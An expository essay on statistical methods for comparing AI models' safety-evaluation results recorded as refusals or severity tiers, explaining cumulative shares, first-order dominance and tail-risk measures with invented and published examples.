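# Comparing AI models' risk profiles when outcomes are ordinal or binary

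## What refusals, severity tiers and rankings measure

In a typical safety evaluation of an AI model, evaluators send the model a set of prompts, and a person or another AI model grades the responses. The grader usually records whether the model refused, assigns each response to one of a few severity tiers, or picks the worse of two responses, rather than measuring the amount of harm. These results show which responses are worse, but not by how much. Comparing two models then means comparing how their responses are distributed across the tiers, and much of ordinary statistics, including the average, requires distances between tiers that the scale doesn't define. Economists faced the same problem when they compared populations by self-reported health or happiness, and several of the methods for dealing with it come from their work.

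### Four kinds of result

The simplest result is binary. For example, an evaluator asks a model for instructions for making a weapon and records whether the model refuses. Repeating this over many prompts gives a refusal rate, or an attack success rate, which is the share of hostile prompts that get a harmful answer. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) describes such rates as the usual output of safety evaluations.

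An ordinal result has more than two categories, in a known order, with no meaningful distances between them. Hu and colleagues had annotators label 1,250 responses from two OpenAI models on a four-level severity scale. They counted 1,109 responses as Safe, 95 as Low, 39 as Medium and 7 as High, using the most severe label when a response had several kinds of harm. A binary record would combine the Low, Medium and High responses into a single count of 141 harmful responses.

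With a cardinal result the distances do mean something. Suppose that an AI agent runs a faulty command and takes a hospital's booking system offline. An outage of 40 minutes exceeds one of 30 by as much as 30 exceeds 20, and it is twice as long as one of 20. The psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, gives periods of time as an example of a quantity that can properly be doubled. (Whether an outage of twice the length does twice the damage is a further question. The length is cardinal either way.)

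A relative ranking compares outcomes only with one another. In *CAPSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI agents that act in physical surroundings, two language models scored each hazard from 1 to 10, and the researchers divided the averaged scores into four degrees: low, moderate, high and severe. To check the result, they asked people to rank the hazards in 30 pairs, each drawn from two different degrees. People agreed with the assigned degrees for 28 of the 30 pairs (93.3%). This is decent support for the order of the four degrees, though the sample is small. It is not evidence about the size of the gaps between them, because people ranked the hazards in each pair without reporting how far apart they were.

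Rankings also don't show how good or bad a model is in absolute terms. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) point out in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* that a comparison can put one response above another but cannot record that both are bad. A model that wins all its comparisons may only have been compared with worse models.

### Renumbering the tiers

People who work with tiers nearly always number them, and are then tempted to do arithmetic with the numbers. Stevens's paper is the standard source on which arithmetic is valid. It proposes classifying scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information. Lengths can be multiplied by a constant, as when inches are converted to centimetres. Temperatures can be both multiplied and shifted, as when Celsius is converted to Fahrenheit. The numbers on an ordinal scale can be changed in any way that preserves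 their order. For example, the Mohs scale of mineral hardness runs from 1 for the softest minerals to 10 for the hardest, but the numbers 1, 2, 5, 40 and so on would work just as well, provided that harder minerals kept higher numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* observes that, in surveys that ask for agreement on a scale from 1 to 7, there is no obvious reason to think that the step from 5 to 6 matches the step from 6 to 7.

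Hu and colleagues number four severity levels 0, 1, 2 and 3, while Microsoft's *Harm categories*, the documentation for a commercial content filter, numbers the same levels 0, 2, 4 and 6. The average severity of the 1,250 responses is about 0.16 with the first set of numbers and about 0.31 with the second, though the responses are the same. This particular renumbering can't change which of two models has the higher average, because it doubles every step.

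Renumbering severity tiers unevenly can change which model looks worse. Suppose one model gives two Medium responses and another gives one High and one Safe. If the tiers are numbered from 0 for Safe to 3 for High, the first model looks worse, with a total of 4 against 3. Changing High to 10 keeps the tiers in the same order, but the second model now looks worse, with a total of 10 against 4. The responses are the same in both cases, so the verdict depends on the number assigned to High. Under any numbering, it remains true that only the second model gave a High response.

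Any comparison of tiered results can therefore be tested by renumbering the tiers while keeping their order. If some renumbering changes the conclusion, the conclusion depends on the numbers chosen as well as the responses recorded. It may still be correct, since there may be excellent reasons for treating one High response as five times as bad as a Medium one, but it then depends on those reasons, which need their own defence. Binary results always pass this test. With only two categories, differences in models' averages depend only on their shares of failures, so every numbering that keeps the two categories in the same order ranks the models the same way.

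Recent evaluations differ on whether to average severity scores. *MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for models that take images as well as text, uses GPT-4o to score the harm behind each test item from 0 to 10 and proposes an "Average Harm Severity" as one of the metrics for comparing models. On that scale, harm changes from reversible to irreversible between 3 and 4, and from non-lethal to lethal or catastrophic between 6 and 7. An average counts each of those steps as one point, the same as the step from 7 to 8. The medical evaluation *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 5 and takes the highest score across types of risk as a response's overall risk, because "severity is ordinal, not additive". Unlike a sum, a maximum picks out the same tier under any numbering that keeps the tiers in order.

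Stevens thought that, strictly, means have no place on ordinal scales, but he allowed a "pragmatic sanction" for them because they often lead to fruitful results. The best evidence on how much this matters in practice comes from research on happiness, where surveys offer answers such as "very", "pretty" and "not too" happy. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, examined nine prominent areas of that research and found that none met the conditions for ranking two groups' average happiness without extra assumptions. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, reproduced some 28,000 estimates from 73 papers on wellbeing in leading economics journals and looked for the mildest renumbering of the answers that would flip the sign of each. About 60% of the estimates flip under some renumbering that preserves the order of the answers. Kaiser and Lepinteur's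 own experiments suggest that people use such scales only mildly unevenly, and only about 25% of the estimates flip under a renumbering that is plausible given that use.

So averaging happiness scores is less reckless than the pure theory implies, and around 40% of the results hold under any numbering. Averaging severity tiers, however, needs further evidence to justify it. Kaiser and Lepinteur studied people rating their own feelings on a numbered scale, and people may well space such answers roughly evenly. A severity rubric instead defines its tiers in words. In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), a study of the advice that language models give to users, level 7 covers death, permanent disability and complete financial ruin, level 5 covers job loss and major debt, and level 2 covers a brief inconvenience. These descriptions don't make the steps equal, and most readers will suspect that the steps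 near the top are far larger.

Even the direction of the numbers is a convention. The same rubric gives 7 to the worst outcome on its scale for harm, but to the best on its scale for the adequacy of safeguards. From here on, tier 1 is the worst tier, and higher numbers mean milder outcomes. Economists who write about ordered categories mostly number them this way too.

### Risk profiles, cuts and crossings

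A model's *risk profile* is the share of its responses that falls in each tier. Using shares lets us compare evaluations of different sizes.

A *cut* is a boundary between two adjacent tiers. It splits the outcomes into "this bad or worse" and "better". Four tiers have three cuts, and each cut turns the ordinal result into a binary one. The *cumulative share* at a cut, written F(i), is the share of responses in tier i or any worse tier. If p(1) is the share in tier 1, p(2) the share in tier 2, and so on, then

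F(i) = p(1) + p(2) + … + p(i).

Of the 1,250 responses that Hu and colleagues labelled, 7 are High (tier 1), 46 are Medium or worse, and 141 are Low or worse, which gives cumulative shares of 0.6%, 3.7% and 11.3%. The mildest tier needs no entry because its cumulative share is always 100%. Subtracting neighbouring figures recovers the original profile. Renumbering the tiers doesn't change the cumulative shares as long as the tiers stay in the same order.

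An invented example illustrates the methods. Four models, A to D, each gave 1,000 responses to the same mix of prompts, and graders sorted the responses into four tiers: severe, serious, minor and harmless.

| Model | Tier 1: severe | Tier 2: serious | Tier 3: minor | Tier 4: harmless | Severe (cumulative) | Serious or worse | Minor or worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 40 | 150 | 800 | 10 | 50 | 200 |
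| B | 20 | 60 | 170 | 750 | 20 | 80 | 250 |
| C | 4 | 46 | 160 | 790 | 4 | 50 | 210 |
| D | 8 | 42 | 300 | 650 | 8 | 50 | 350 |

The first four columns of figures are the counts in each tier, and the last three are the cumulative counts at the three cuts. Model D, for instance, gave 8 severe responses, 50 that were serious or worse (8 + 42), and 350 that were minor or worse (50 + 300). Dividing by 1,000 gives cumulative shares of 0.8%, 5% and 35%.

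Two profiles *cross* when one model has the lower cumulative share at one cut and the other model has the lower share at another. The profiles of models A and C cross because C gave fewer severe responses (4 against 10), but A gave fewer responses that were minor or worse (200 against 210). They are level at the middle cut, with 50 each. Someone who cares mainly about the worst outcomes will look at the first cut and someone who cares about any failure will look at the third, and the profiles alone are not enough to decide which of them is right.

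That possibility is why the rankings discussed later are often *partial orders*. In a partial order, if one item ranks above a second and the second ranks above a third, then the first ranks above the third, but some pairs may be unranked. For example, suppose one box counts as bigger than another only when it is at least as tall and at least as wide, and is larger in at least one of the two. Then a tall narrow box and a short wide one are unranked, but they are not equal in size. This distinction matters for safety results. If two models are unranked, the order of the tiers doesn't give enough information to decide between them, but a further judgement about how bad each tier is might. A single number such as a refusal rate ranks every pair except exact ties, but it does so by ignoring every cut except one.

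### From people to responses

Welfare economists, who study how well off people are, have long compared populations on scales of this kind. In *Better Off?*, Jenkins compares the distributions of wellbeing in New Zealand and Australia using people's reports of their life satisfaction or health. In a later article that presents software for such comparisons, Jenkins argues that economists should replace the methods built for income with a parallel set that uses only the order of the answers. Gravel, Magdalou and Moyes (2021) supply much of the theory in *Ranking distributions of an ordinal variable*. They place each member of a population in one of several categories, ordered from worst to best, and require that every comparison stay the same under any renumbering of the categories that preserves their order.

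*Assessing Deprivation with Ordinal Variables* (Seth and Yalonetzky, 2018) reports that in Sylhet province, Bangladesh, the share of people with inadequate sanitation fell from around 70% in 2007 to nearly 63% in 2011. Over the same period, the share with no facilities at all, who had to defecate in the open, rose from around 2% to more than 12%. In the vocabulary above, the profiles for 2007 and 2011 cross. An official who looked only at the first figure would have reported progress even though the worst category grew about sixfold. An AI developer who publishes only an overall failure rate could likewise report that a new version of a model has improved when its most severe failures have become more common.

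These economists were not writing about AI models, so applying their work to models requires a substitute for the person. The natural candidate is a single response to a single prompt. A population then becomes a collection of responses, and a person's category of health or sanitation becomes a response's severity tier. The arithmetic stays the same. Gravel and colleagues' explicit assumption that it makes no difference which individual is in which category also carries over, so a severe response counts the same whichever prompt produced it. The ethical reasons carry over less neatly, because a response has no claim to help, as a person in the worst category does. Any special concern for the worst tier has to come from what such responses do to people.

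Another difference, more important in practice, is that Sylhet has a population whether or not anyone surveys it, whereas the population of responses exists only because someone chose the prompts. Different prompts would have produced a different profile for the same model. If a model gives severe responses to 5% of hostile prompts and 0.1% of ordinary ones, a test of 500 hostile and 500 ordinary prompts would produce about 25 severe responses on average. A test of 10 hostile and 990 ordinary prompts would produce one or two.

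A profile therefore describes a model on a particular mix of prompts, under particular settings. Hu and colleagues had annotators write prompts to cover four kinds of harm at every level of severity, and ran them with content filtering switched off, so the 11.3% of responses that were harmful is not an estimate of how often users meet harm in ordinary use. The figure also doesn't help in choosing between the two models tested. GPT-4 answered 289 of the prompts and GPT-5.1 answered a different 961, so a gap between their profiles might only mean that one model got harder prompts. To test whether their method could be reproduced on public data, Hu and colleagues also gave six models the same 600 prompts, so gaps between those models' profiles can't be due to different prompts.

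## Why methods for continuous scores fail on tiers

*Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) compares models' whole score distributions using a method adapted from finance, where analysts compare investments by their full range of returns and pay special attention to losses. The method suits scores when the distances between them are meaningful. On severity tiers, it can rank the same two models in either order, depending on how the tiers are numbered.

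### Dominance between score distributions

Suppose every response has a numerical score, with higher scores better, and a model's responses are sorted from worst to best. The score a fraction t of the way through the sorted list is the *quantile* at t. A model has first-order dominance over a rival if its quantile is at least as high at every t. With 1,000 responses each, this means its worst response scores at least as high as the rival's worst, its second-worst at least as high as the rival's second-worst, and so on. Anyone who prefers higher scores should then prefer that model, whatever their attitude to risk.

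Second-order dominance is less demanding. It compares the models' *tail value at risk*, which is the average score of the worst fraction t of a model's responses. One model has second-order dominance over another if this average is at least as high for every fraction, from the worst 1% to the whole set, so the dominant model never has the lower mean. Everyone who is averse to risk should prefer it, where risk aversion means that an extra point matters more at the bottom of the scale than at the top. This definition makes sense only if a point is the same size at both ends.

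Real distributions often cross, so neither kind of dominance may hold. Even when one model does dominate, samples can't confirm it in general. del Barrio, Cuesta-Albertos and Matrán (2017), in *An optimal transportation approach for assessing almost stochastic order*, note that no valid test of first-order dominance does better than one that ignores the data and declares dominance at random 5% of the time. They therefore proposed measuring how far a model falls short. If Q(t) is the model's quantile and R(t) is the rival's, the *violation ratio* is

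∫ max(R(t) − Q(t), 0)² dt ÷ ∫ (R(t) − Q(t))² dt.

The numerator covers only the quantiles where the rival is ahead, and the denominator covers every quantile where the two differ. A ratio of 0 means the model dominates, and a ratio of 1 means the rival does. Nitsure and colleagues added a second-order version, which uses running totals of the quantiles.

An evaluator could accept any ratio below some threshold, such as 0.25, as close enough to dominance, but with a dozen models it is hard to find one threshold that gives a consistent ranking. Nitsure and colleagues instead average each model's violation ratios against all the other models and rank the model with the lowest average first, which they call relative dominance. To test whether the differences could be due to chance, they use a bootstrap, redrawing each model's scores at random from the observed ones 1,000 times to see how much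 the ratios vary. They then tighten the significance level to account for the number of pairs compared, and count wins to produce a single ranking.

They tried this on two risks. For toxicity, five open models each completed about 20,000 prompts ten times, and an automatic scorer rated the text. MosaicML's MPT 30B ranked first overall, and the Llama 2 models ranked lower as they got larger. On toxic prompts alone, Llama 2 70B came fourth when the scorer rated only the completion and first when it rated the prompt and completion together. For instruction following, they compared 12 models on 5,000 test items. Flan-T5 came sixth by average win rate but last by second-order relative dominance, because a win rate doesn't measure how badly a model loses. The method is the lasting contribution, since these models are now long out of date.

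One of the data sets was ordinal from the start. ChatGPT had compared the models' answers in pairs, with four possible verdicts: the first is better, the second is better, both are good, or both are bad. Nitsure and colleagues turned the verdicts into numbers (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0.5 or −0.5 for ties), added them up, and smoothed the totals as if they were continuous. In the formula they give, both kinds of tie cancel to zero, so a model gets the same score whether both answers are good or both are bad.

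### Averages of the worst cases

Later work also focuses on the worst outputs. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) develops a way to search for rare, severe behaviour while tracking its probability, and suggests comparing candidate models by tail risk. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) gave 11 models the same 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three AI judges rated each answer for bias, fairness, ethics and reliability. The researchers combined the ratings into one loss per prompt and ranked the models by their average loss on the worst 5% of prompts. This is tail value at risk with the direction reversed, so higher numbers are worse.

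The average loss on a model's worst prompts ranged from 1.69 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 8.40 for Llama 3.1 405B. This measure sometimes ranks models differently from the ordinary mean. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly lower mean loss than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.449 against 0.463) but a higher average on its worst prompts (3.78 against 3.50), although the confidence intervals overlap. Abhishek and colleagues give gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-Chat as their example of a changed decision, but it is a poor example because the two models rank seventh and eighth on both measures in their table.

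SHARP recommends sorting models into "risk tiers" (groups of models, not tiers of severity), with models whose intervals overlap in the same group. It warns in an appendix that overlap is not a valid test of whether two models differ. There, it resamples the difference between each pair directly and finds that 44 of the 55 pairs are separable. Resampling is a sensible way to handle sampling error, but it takes the scores as given. The judges rated severity from 1 to 10, and SHARP rescales those ratings "under the assumption of equal intervals between adjacent ratings", even though its limitations section calls them ordinal.

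In SHARP's tables, the choice of scale changes how some models rank. SHARP computes a harm score between 0 and 1 for each prompt, then converts it to a logarithmic loss. The conversion keeps the prompts in the same order, so a model's worst 5% of prompts are the same on both scales. Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro has the worse tail on the first scale (0.971 against 0.967 for Qwen3 235B), and Qwen3 has the worse tail on the second (3.895 against 3.868). DeepSeek-Chat and Mistral Large also swap places on their overall means. Both pairs are too close for SHARP's resampling to separate on tail risk, and the models at the top and bottom of the ranking are the same on both scales. The choice of scale therefore decides close comparisons, which are often the ones a buyer or regulator needs help with.

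In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) applied dominance to training. The established approach, Safe RLHF, trains a model to be as helpful as possible while keeping the average predicted harm of its responses under a limit. Their alternative, RAD, lines up the predicted harms of the new model's responses against those of the starting model's and requires the reductions to add up to a set total. Developers can give extra weight to the responses with the highest predicted harm. The constraint is looser than dominance because it counts reductions in predicted harm without subtracting increases. According to the paper, the increases typically shrink towards zero during training.

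Chittepu and colleagues tested seven versions of RAD on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. Their cost model classified 93% of responses as safe after Safe RLHF and between 88% and 97% after RAD, with five of the seven versions above 93%. The version that uses only the worst costs did best. RAD's costs are continuous, but they come from people's judgements of which of two responses was more harmful. The Bradley–Terry statistical model spaced the responses by how predictably people picked one over the other. Two responses can therefore have very different costs because everyone agrees which is worse, even if neither does much harm.

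### Changing the steps between tiers

In the invented example, whether model A or model C looks safer depends on the scores assigned to the four tiers. A gave 10 severe, 40 serious and 150 minor responses, and C gave 4, 46 and 160. If severe responses score 3, serious ones 2, minor ones 1 and harmless ones 0, A looks safer, with an average of 0.260 against 0.264 for C. If the scores are 10, 3, 1 and 0, C looks safer because it averages 0.338 and A averages 0.370.

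Compared with A, C has six responses that are serious instead of severe, and ten that are minor instead of harmless. So C has the better average whenever the step in score from serious to severe is more than 10/6, or about 1.67, times the step from harmless to minor.

The violation ratio has the same weakness. When each model's 1,000 responses are sorted from worst to best, A's are severe and C's are serious in places 5 to 10, A's are harmless and C's are minor in places 201 to 210, and the two match everywhere else. With equal steps between tiers, the ratio for "C dominates A" is 10 ÷ (10 + 6) = 0.625, and the ratio for "A dominates C" is 0.375, so A ranks higher. Because the ratio squares each difference, doubling only the step from serious to severe makes the six places where C is ahead count four times as much. The ratio for "C dominates A" then falls to 10 ÷ (10 + 24), or about 0.29,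 and C ranks higher.

The relative dominance ranking of all four invented models also depends on the step sizes between tiers. With equal steps the ranking is A, C, B, D. Doubling the top step gives C, A, B, D, and tripling it gives C, A, D, B. Changing the step sizes can also create second-order dominance. With equal steps, C has the better average over the worst 5% of responses and A has the better average over the worst 25%, so neither dominates the other. With the top step doubled, C's average is at least as good as A's for every fraction, so C dominates A.

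Nitsure and colleagues also define a second form of the violation ratio, which squares the differences between cumulative shares rather than between scores. The table compares both forms with mean severity. If the violation ratio for "C dominates A" is above 0.5, A ranks ahead of C.

| Statistic | Equal steps | Top step doubled | C comes first once the top step exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean severity | A first (A 0.260, C 0.264) | C first (A 0.270, C 0.268) | 1.67 bottom steps |
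| Violation ratio, from quantiles | A first (0.625) | C first (0.294) | 1.29 bottom steps |
| Violation ratio, from cumulative shares | A first (0.735) | A first (0.581) | 2.78 bottom steps |

So even people who agree on the scores can get different winners from two versions of the same statistic.

del Barrio, Cuesta-Albertos and Matrán (2018), in *Some Indices to Measure Departures from Stochastic Order*, argue that a measure of this kind should ideally survive any renumbering that keeps the order, and point out that an earlier relative of the violation ratio does not. One that does is the fraction of places on the line where the supposed winner is behind, which Francis Galton used in 1876 to answer a question from Charles Darwin. By that measure A is ahead of C in 1% of places and behind in 0.6%. But it gets its stability by counting a severe response in place of a serious one the same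 as a minor response in place of a harmless one, and many people will reject that.

Tail averages can also mislead when many responses share a tier. SHARP defines the tail as every prompt whose loss is at or above the 95th percentile. Its losses combine many ratings and probably have few ties near the top, so the definition does little harm there. On four tiers, it can rank models in the wrong order. Model D gave 8 severe, 42 serious and 300 minor responses. Exactly 95% of its responses are minor or harmless, so its 95th percentile falls in the minor tier, and its "worst 5%" includes all 350 responses that are minor or worse. With equal steps between tiers, their average severity is 1.17. The same calculation gives C an average of 1.26 over 210 responses. C looks riskier because D's extra minor failures lower D's average, even though C has no more responses than D at any cut and fewer at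 two of them. Averaging exactly the worst 50 responses from each model fixes this, and C then has the lower average (2.08 against 2.16).

### Jumps and ties at a cut

The significance tests also have difficulty with tiers because they rely on central limit theorems, under which an estimated violation ratio follows a bell curve around its true value in large samples. del Barrio and colleagues prove theirs for scores that fill an unbroken interval. The second-order theorem of Nitsure and colleagues requires a smooth density, a curve showing how concentrated the scores are at each point. With four tiers, every score is one of four isolated points, so there is no density, and the quantiles jump from one tier to the next.

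This matters because the conclusion can also fail. On tiers, the quantile form of the ratio depends on the absolute gap between two models' cumulative shares at each cut. When the true shares are equal, sampling error can only make that gap look bigger. A and C are level at the middle cut. If the true share there is 5% for both, two new independent samples of 1,000 responses will differ by about eight responses on average. That is similar to the differences of six and ten responses at the other two cuts, which are supposed to decide the comparison.

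Sommerfeld and Munk (2016), in *Inference for empirical Wasserstein distances on finite spaces*, worked out the large-sample behaviour of the distance whose square forms the bottom line of the ratio, for outcomes that fall on finitely many points. The limit need not be a bell curve. They also show that the ordinary bootstrap is inconsistent for this distance, so it can give the wrong margin of error however large the sample, while redrawing a much smaller number of responses each time does work. The trouble largely fades when the models clearly differ at every cut. The form of the ratio based on cumulative shares avoids it as well, and Nitsure and colleagues prove that the bootstrap works for that form without assuming a density. They ran their experiments with the quantile form, however, and both forms still need someone to choose the steps. (Other tests, designed for counts in categories,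 are a better fit for tiers.)

A finer scale may not help much, because graders don't always use all of it. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), an AI judge scored 2,046 descriptions of play in a moon-landing game from 0 to 10. It gave 731 of them a 9 and 274 a 0, and half of the comparisons based on its scores were ties. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) found that two AI judges of mathematical solutions put most of their scores near 10, while two others used much of the scale. Changing the grading prompt shifted the scores of the two judges that used more of the scale, but had little effect on how they ranked the solutions. This is some evidence that a judge's rankings are more trustworthy than its scores.

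### When scores can be defended

Assigning scores to tiers can still be legitimate. Suppose an AI agent handles a company's payments, and evaluators define the tiers by estimated loss: nothing, under £1,000, £1,000 to £100,000, and over £100,000. These tiers come from a cardinal quantity, so evaluators can reasonably want an average loss.

But such a claim requires an estimate of the typical loss within each tier as well as the tier boundaries, and the top tier has no upper limit. The typical loss in each tier must also be about the same for both models. If A's 10 severe errors cost £150,000 each and C's 4 cost £2 million each, the totals are £1.5 million and £8 million, and any score that treats severe errors alike will hide the difference. If the evaluators have recorded the individual losses, they should compare those directly, using the methods for continuous scores.

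Scores can also express a value judgement. Abhishek and colleagues defend the weights they use to combine ratings as stated preferences that another institution could reasonably change. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) found that, in public evaluations of AI agents, the rule for turning results into utility can change which system ranks first. Anyone who publishes a ranking based on scores should therefore state the scores and report the smallest change in them that would alter the ranking.

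For A and C, that calculation makes the argument much easier. C has the lower average severity if the step from serious to severe is more than 1.67 times the step from harmless to minor, so nobody needs to establish that a severe response is exactly 10 times as bad as a minor one. Few people will dispute that the condition holds if severe means a death and minor means a brief inconvenience, but it is much less clear if the tiers describe degrees of rudeness. Some pairs can be compared without defending any particular scores. Model A has a lower cumulative share than model B at every cut, so A has the lower average under every set of tier weights that respects the order of the tiers.

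## First-order dominance on ordered tiers

A model has first-order dominance over another if its cumulative share is no higher at any cut and lower at one or more. Model A dominates model B because it leads at every cut. If each model has the lower share at some cut, their profiles cross and neither dominates.

The four invented models make six pairs. The figures are cumulative counts out of 1,000 responses, listed in the same order as the models in the first column.

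| Pair | Severe | Serious or worse | Minor or worse | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10, 20 | 50, 80 | 200, 250 | A dominates |
| C and B | 4, 20 | 50, 80 | 210, 250 | C dominates |
| C and D | 4, 8 | 50, 50 | 210, 350 | C dominates, with a tie at one cut |
| A and C | 10, 4 | 50, 50 | 200, 210 | They cross |
| A and D | 10, 8 | 50, 50 | 200, 350 | They cross |
| B and D | 20, 8 | 80, 50 | 250, 350 | They cross |

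Renumbering the tiers can't change any of these results. With a binary outcome there is only one cut, so dominance just means having the lower failure rate.

### Why the cumulative shares are enough

A theorem connects this comparison to two other ways of saying that one profile is better. In the version that Gravel and colleagues prove, the following statements about two different profiles are either all true or all false:

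1. The first model's cumulative share is no higher than the second's at any cut.
2. Someone could turn the second profile into the first by moving responses, one at a time, into the next milder tier.
3. The first model's average badness is no higher under any set of tier weights that respects the order, meaning that no tier counts for less than a milder one.

Gravel and colleagues state the result for populations of equal size and trace it to Lehmann's *Ordered Families of Distributions* (1955) and Quirk and Saposnik's *Admissibility and Measurable Utility Functions* (1962). The result also holds for shares, because copying every response the same number of times leaves a profile unchanged.

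The second statement is easy to check by hand. B's profile becomes A's if 10 responses move from severe to serious, 30 from serious to minor, and 50 from minor to harmless. These numbers are the gaps between the two models' cumulative counts at the three cuts. But they don't imply that A did at least as well as B on every prompt. A's 10 severe responses could all be to prompts that B handled harmlessly, and a hospital that expects to send mostly such prompts should look at them separately.

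The link between the first and third statements takes a few lines of algebra. Write w(1) for the weight of a severe response, w(2) for a serious one, and so on, with w(1) ≥ w(2) ≥ w(3) ≥ w(4). A model's average badness is

p(1)w(1) + p(2)w(2) + p(3)w(3) + p(4)w(4).

Each share p(i) is the difference between neighbouring cumulative shares, F(i) − F(i − 1), with F(0) = 0 and F(4) = 1. Substituting and collecting the terms in each F(i) gives

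w(4) + F(1)[w(1) − w(2)] + F(2)[w(2) − w(3)] + F(3)[w(3) − w(4)].

Mathematicians call this regrouping summation by parts. Each bracket contains the step between two neighbouring tiers, which can't be negative. If one model's F(i) is no higher than another's at every cut, then no term in its sum is higher, so its average badness can't be higher.

The converse also holds. If a model has the higher cumulative share at even one cut, some weights that respect the order rank it worse. One such set gives 1 to every tier on the bad side of that cut and 0 to the rest, which makes average badness equal to the cumulative share at that cut. When two profiles cross, the ranking therefore always depends on the choice of weights.

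The theorem doesn't depend on averaging, because of the second statement. Suppose a regulator thinks the tenth severe response is worse than the first, because repeated failures destroy public trust. No fixed set of tier weights can express that view. But the regulator must still rank A at least as high as B, as long as they look only at the profile and never mark a model down for moving a response to a milder tier. *Stochastic dominance in an ordinal world* (1996) develops dominance rules for ordinal data and shows that they are consistent with maximising expected utility, the standard rule for choice under risk.

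To use dominance, people have to accept the order of the tiers, and that a severe response from one model is about as bad as a severe response from another. Dominance shows which model has the better risk profile, but not by how much. For example, a model that gave 199 responses that were minor or worse, one fewer than A, and otherwise matched A's cumulative counts would still dominate A.

### Ties at a cut

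C and D each gave 50 responses that were serious or worse. C still dominates D because it has the lower count at the other two cuts. Someone who cares only whether a response is at least serious will score the two models equally, but anyone who thinks severe responses are worse than serious ones, or minor ones worse than harmless ones, will prefer C.

*Weak dominance* requires only that a model's share be no higher at any cut, so two identical profiles weakly dominate each other. Strict dominance, in its most demanding sense, requires a lower share at every cut. A dominates B in this sense, so only someone who gives all four tiers the same weight could be indifferent between them. First-order dominance as defined here falls in between, since it allows ties but requires a lower share at one or more cuts. Papers use these terms differently, so it helps to check which definition a paper uses.

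A tie at one cut doesn't prevent a crossing at the others. A and D are also level at the middle cut, but D gave two fewer severe responses and A gave 150 fewer that were minor or worse. A tie in a sample is also weak evidence of a tie in the models' underlying rates. If neither of two models gives a severe response in 1,000 attempts, they tie at the first cut and the milder tiers settle the result, even though one of the models may be several times as likely to fail severely. (Significance tests for dominance have to deal with this.)

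### Crossings and spread

When two profiles cross, one model may be more consistent than the other. In 2004, the economists Allison and Foster made this idea precise for ordered categories with the *median-preserving spread*. The median category contains the middle response when all responses are ordered from worst to best. One distribution is a spread of another if both have the same median category and the first has a larger share of its responses far from it, on both sides. The World Bank book *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* describes such a change as a pair of first-order dominance movements away from the median.

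The more spread-out distribution has a higher cumulative share at every cut below the median category and a lower one at every cut above it. *Inferring Inequality* (Abul Naga, Stapenhurst and Yalonetzky, 2024) illustrates this with US survey data on happiness, recorded in three categories. In the 1972 sample, 13.6% of people were in the lowest category and 37.3% in the highest. In 2002 the figures were 11.3% and 32.9%. The median was in the middle category both times, so the 1972 answers are more spread out than the 2002 answers. The two cumulative distributions cross, so the theorem above can't rank the two years by happiness.

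The idea of a spread adds very little to most safety evaluations. All four invented models give harmless responses most of the time, so the median response is in the best tier and there are no cuts on its better side. The definition then requires only a higher cumulative share at every cut, and B counts as a spread of A because it fails more at every level. The cumulative shares of A and C cross, so neither is a spread of the other.

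Ranking models by spread can give a different order from ranking them by dominance when the median response is harmful, as it might be in a test that uses only successful styles of attack. Suppose a model gives a serious response to all 1,000 prompts, and its developer then fixes 400 of them so that the responses are harmless. The median is still serious, and 400 responses now differ from it, so the spread has increased (in the weak sense, because the two versions tie at the first cut). Yet the fixed model is safer under any weights that count serious responses as worse than harmless ones.

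Less spread therefore doesn't by itself make a model safer. Economists have reason to care about spread because inequality between people may be bad even when nobody is worse off in absolute terms, but that reason doesn't apply to a model's responses.

### Failures or all responses

Dominance compares shares of all responses, including the harmless ones. Evaluators often report severity among failures only, and this can reverse the comparison.

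Suppose model X fails on 10% of prompts and a fifth of its failures are severe, while model Y fails on 2% and half of its failures are severe. In 1,000 responses, X gives 100 failures, 20 of them severe, and Y gives 20 failures, 10 of them severe. Y dominates X because it has fewer failures overall and fewer severe ones, even though a larger share of its failures are severe.

The mistake can also make a bad change look good. If X's developer released a version with 100 more mild failures and no other differences, the severe share of its failures would fall from 20% to 10%, even though the new version would give as many severe responses as before and the old one would dominate it.

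The two kinds of figure are connected by a simple product:

F(i) = failure rate × share of failures in tier i or worse.

If one model fails no more often than another, and the share of its failures at or above each severity tier is no larger, then its cumulative shares can't be higher at any tier. When one of these factors is lower and the other is higher, comparing the models requires multiplying the failure rate by the share of failures at or above each tier. Severity among failures is also useful for other purposes, such as working out how a training method affects the failures that remain.

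### OpenAI's safe-completion study

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) report severity both ways in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. OpenAI had trained its earlier models to comply or refuse based on the user's apparent intent. As a result, o3 fully answered a neutrally worded technical question about igniting fireworks but refused when the same request was worded more suspiciously. Safe-completion training instead bases the reward on the response, multiplying a helpfulness score by a safety score. The safety score is 1 for a response that complies with the policy, 0 for a severe violation, and in between for a mild one. The reward therefore favors making failures milder as well as rarer.

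The researchers took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic and collected four responses per prompt from each model. They compared two pairs of models. The controlled pair differed only in safety training. The production pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differed in architecture, training data and general ability, so a gap between them can't be attributed to safe-completion training alone.

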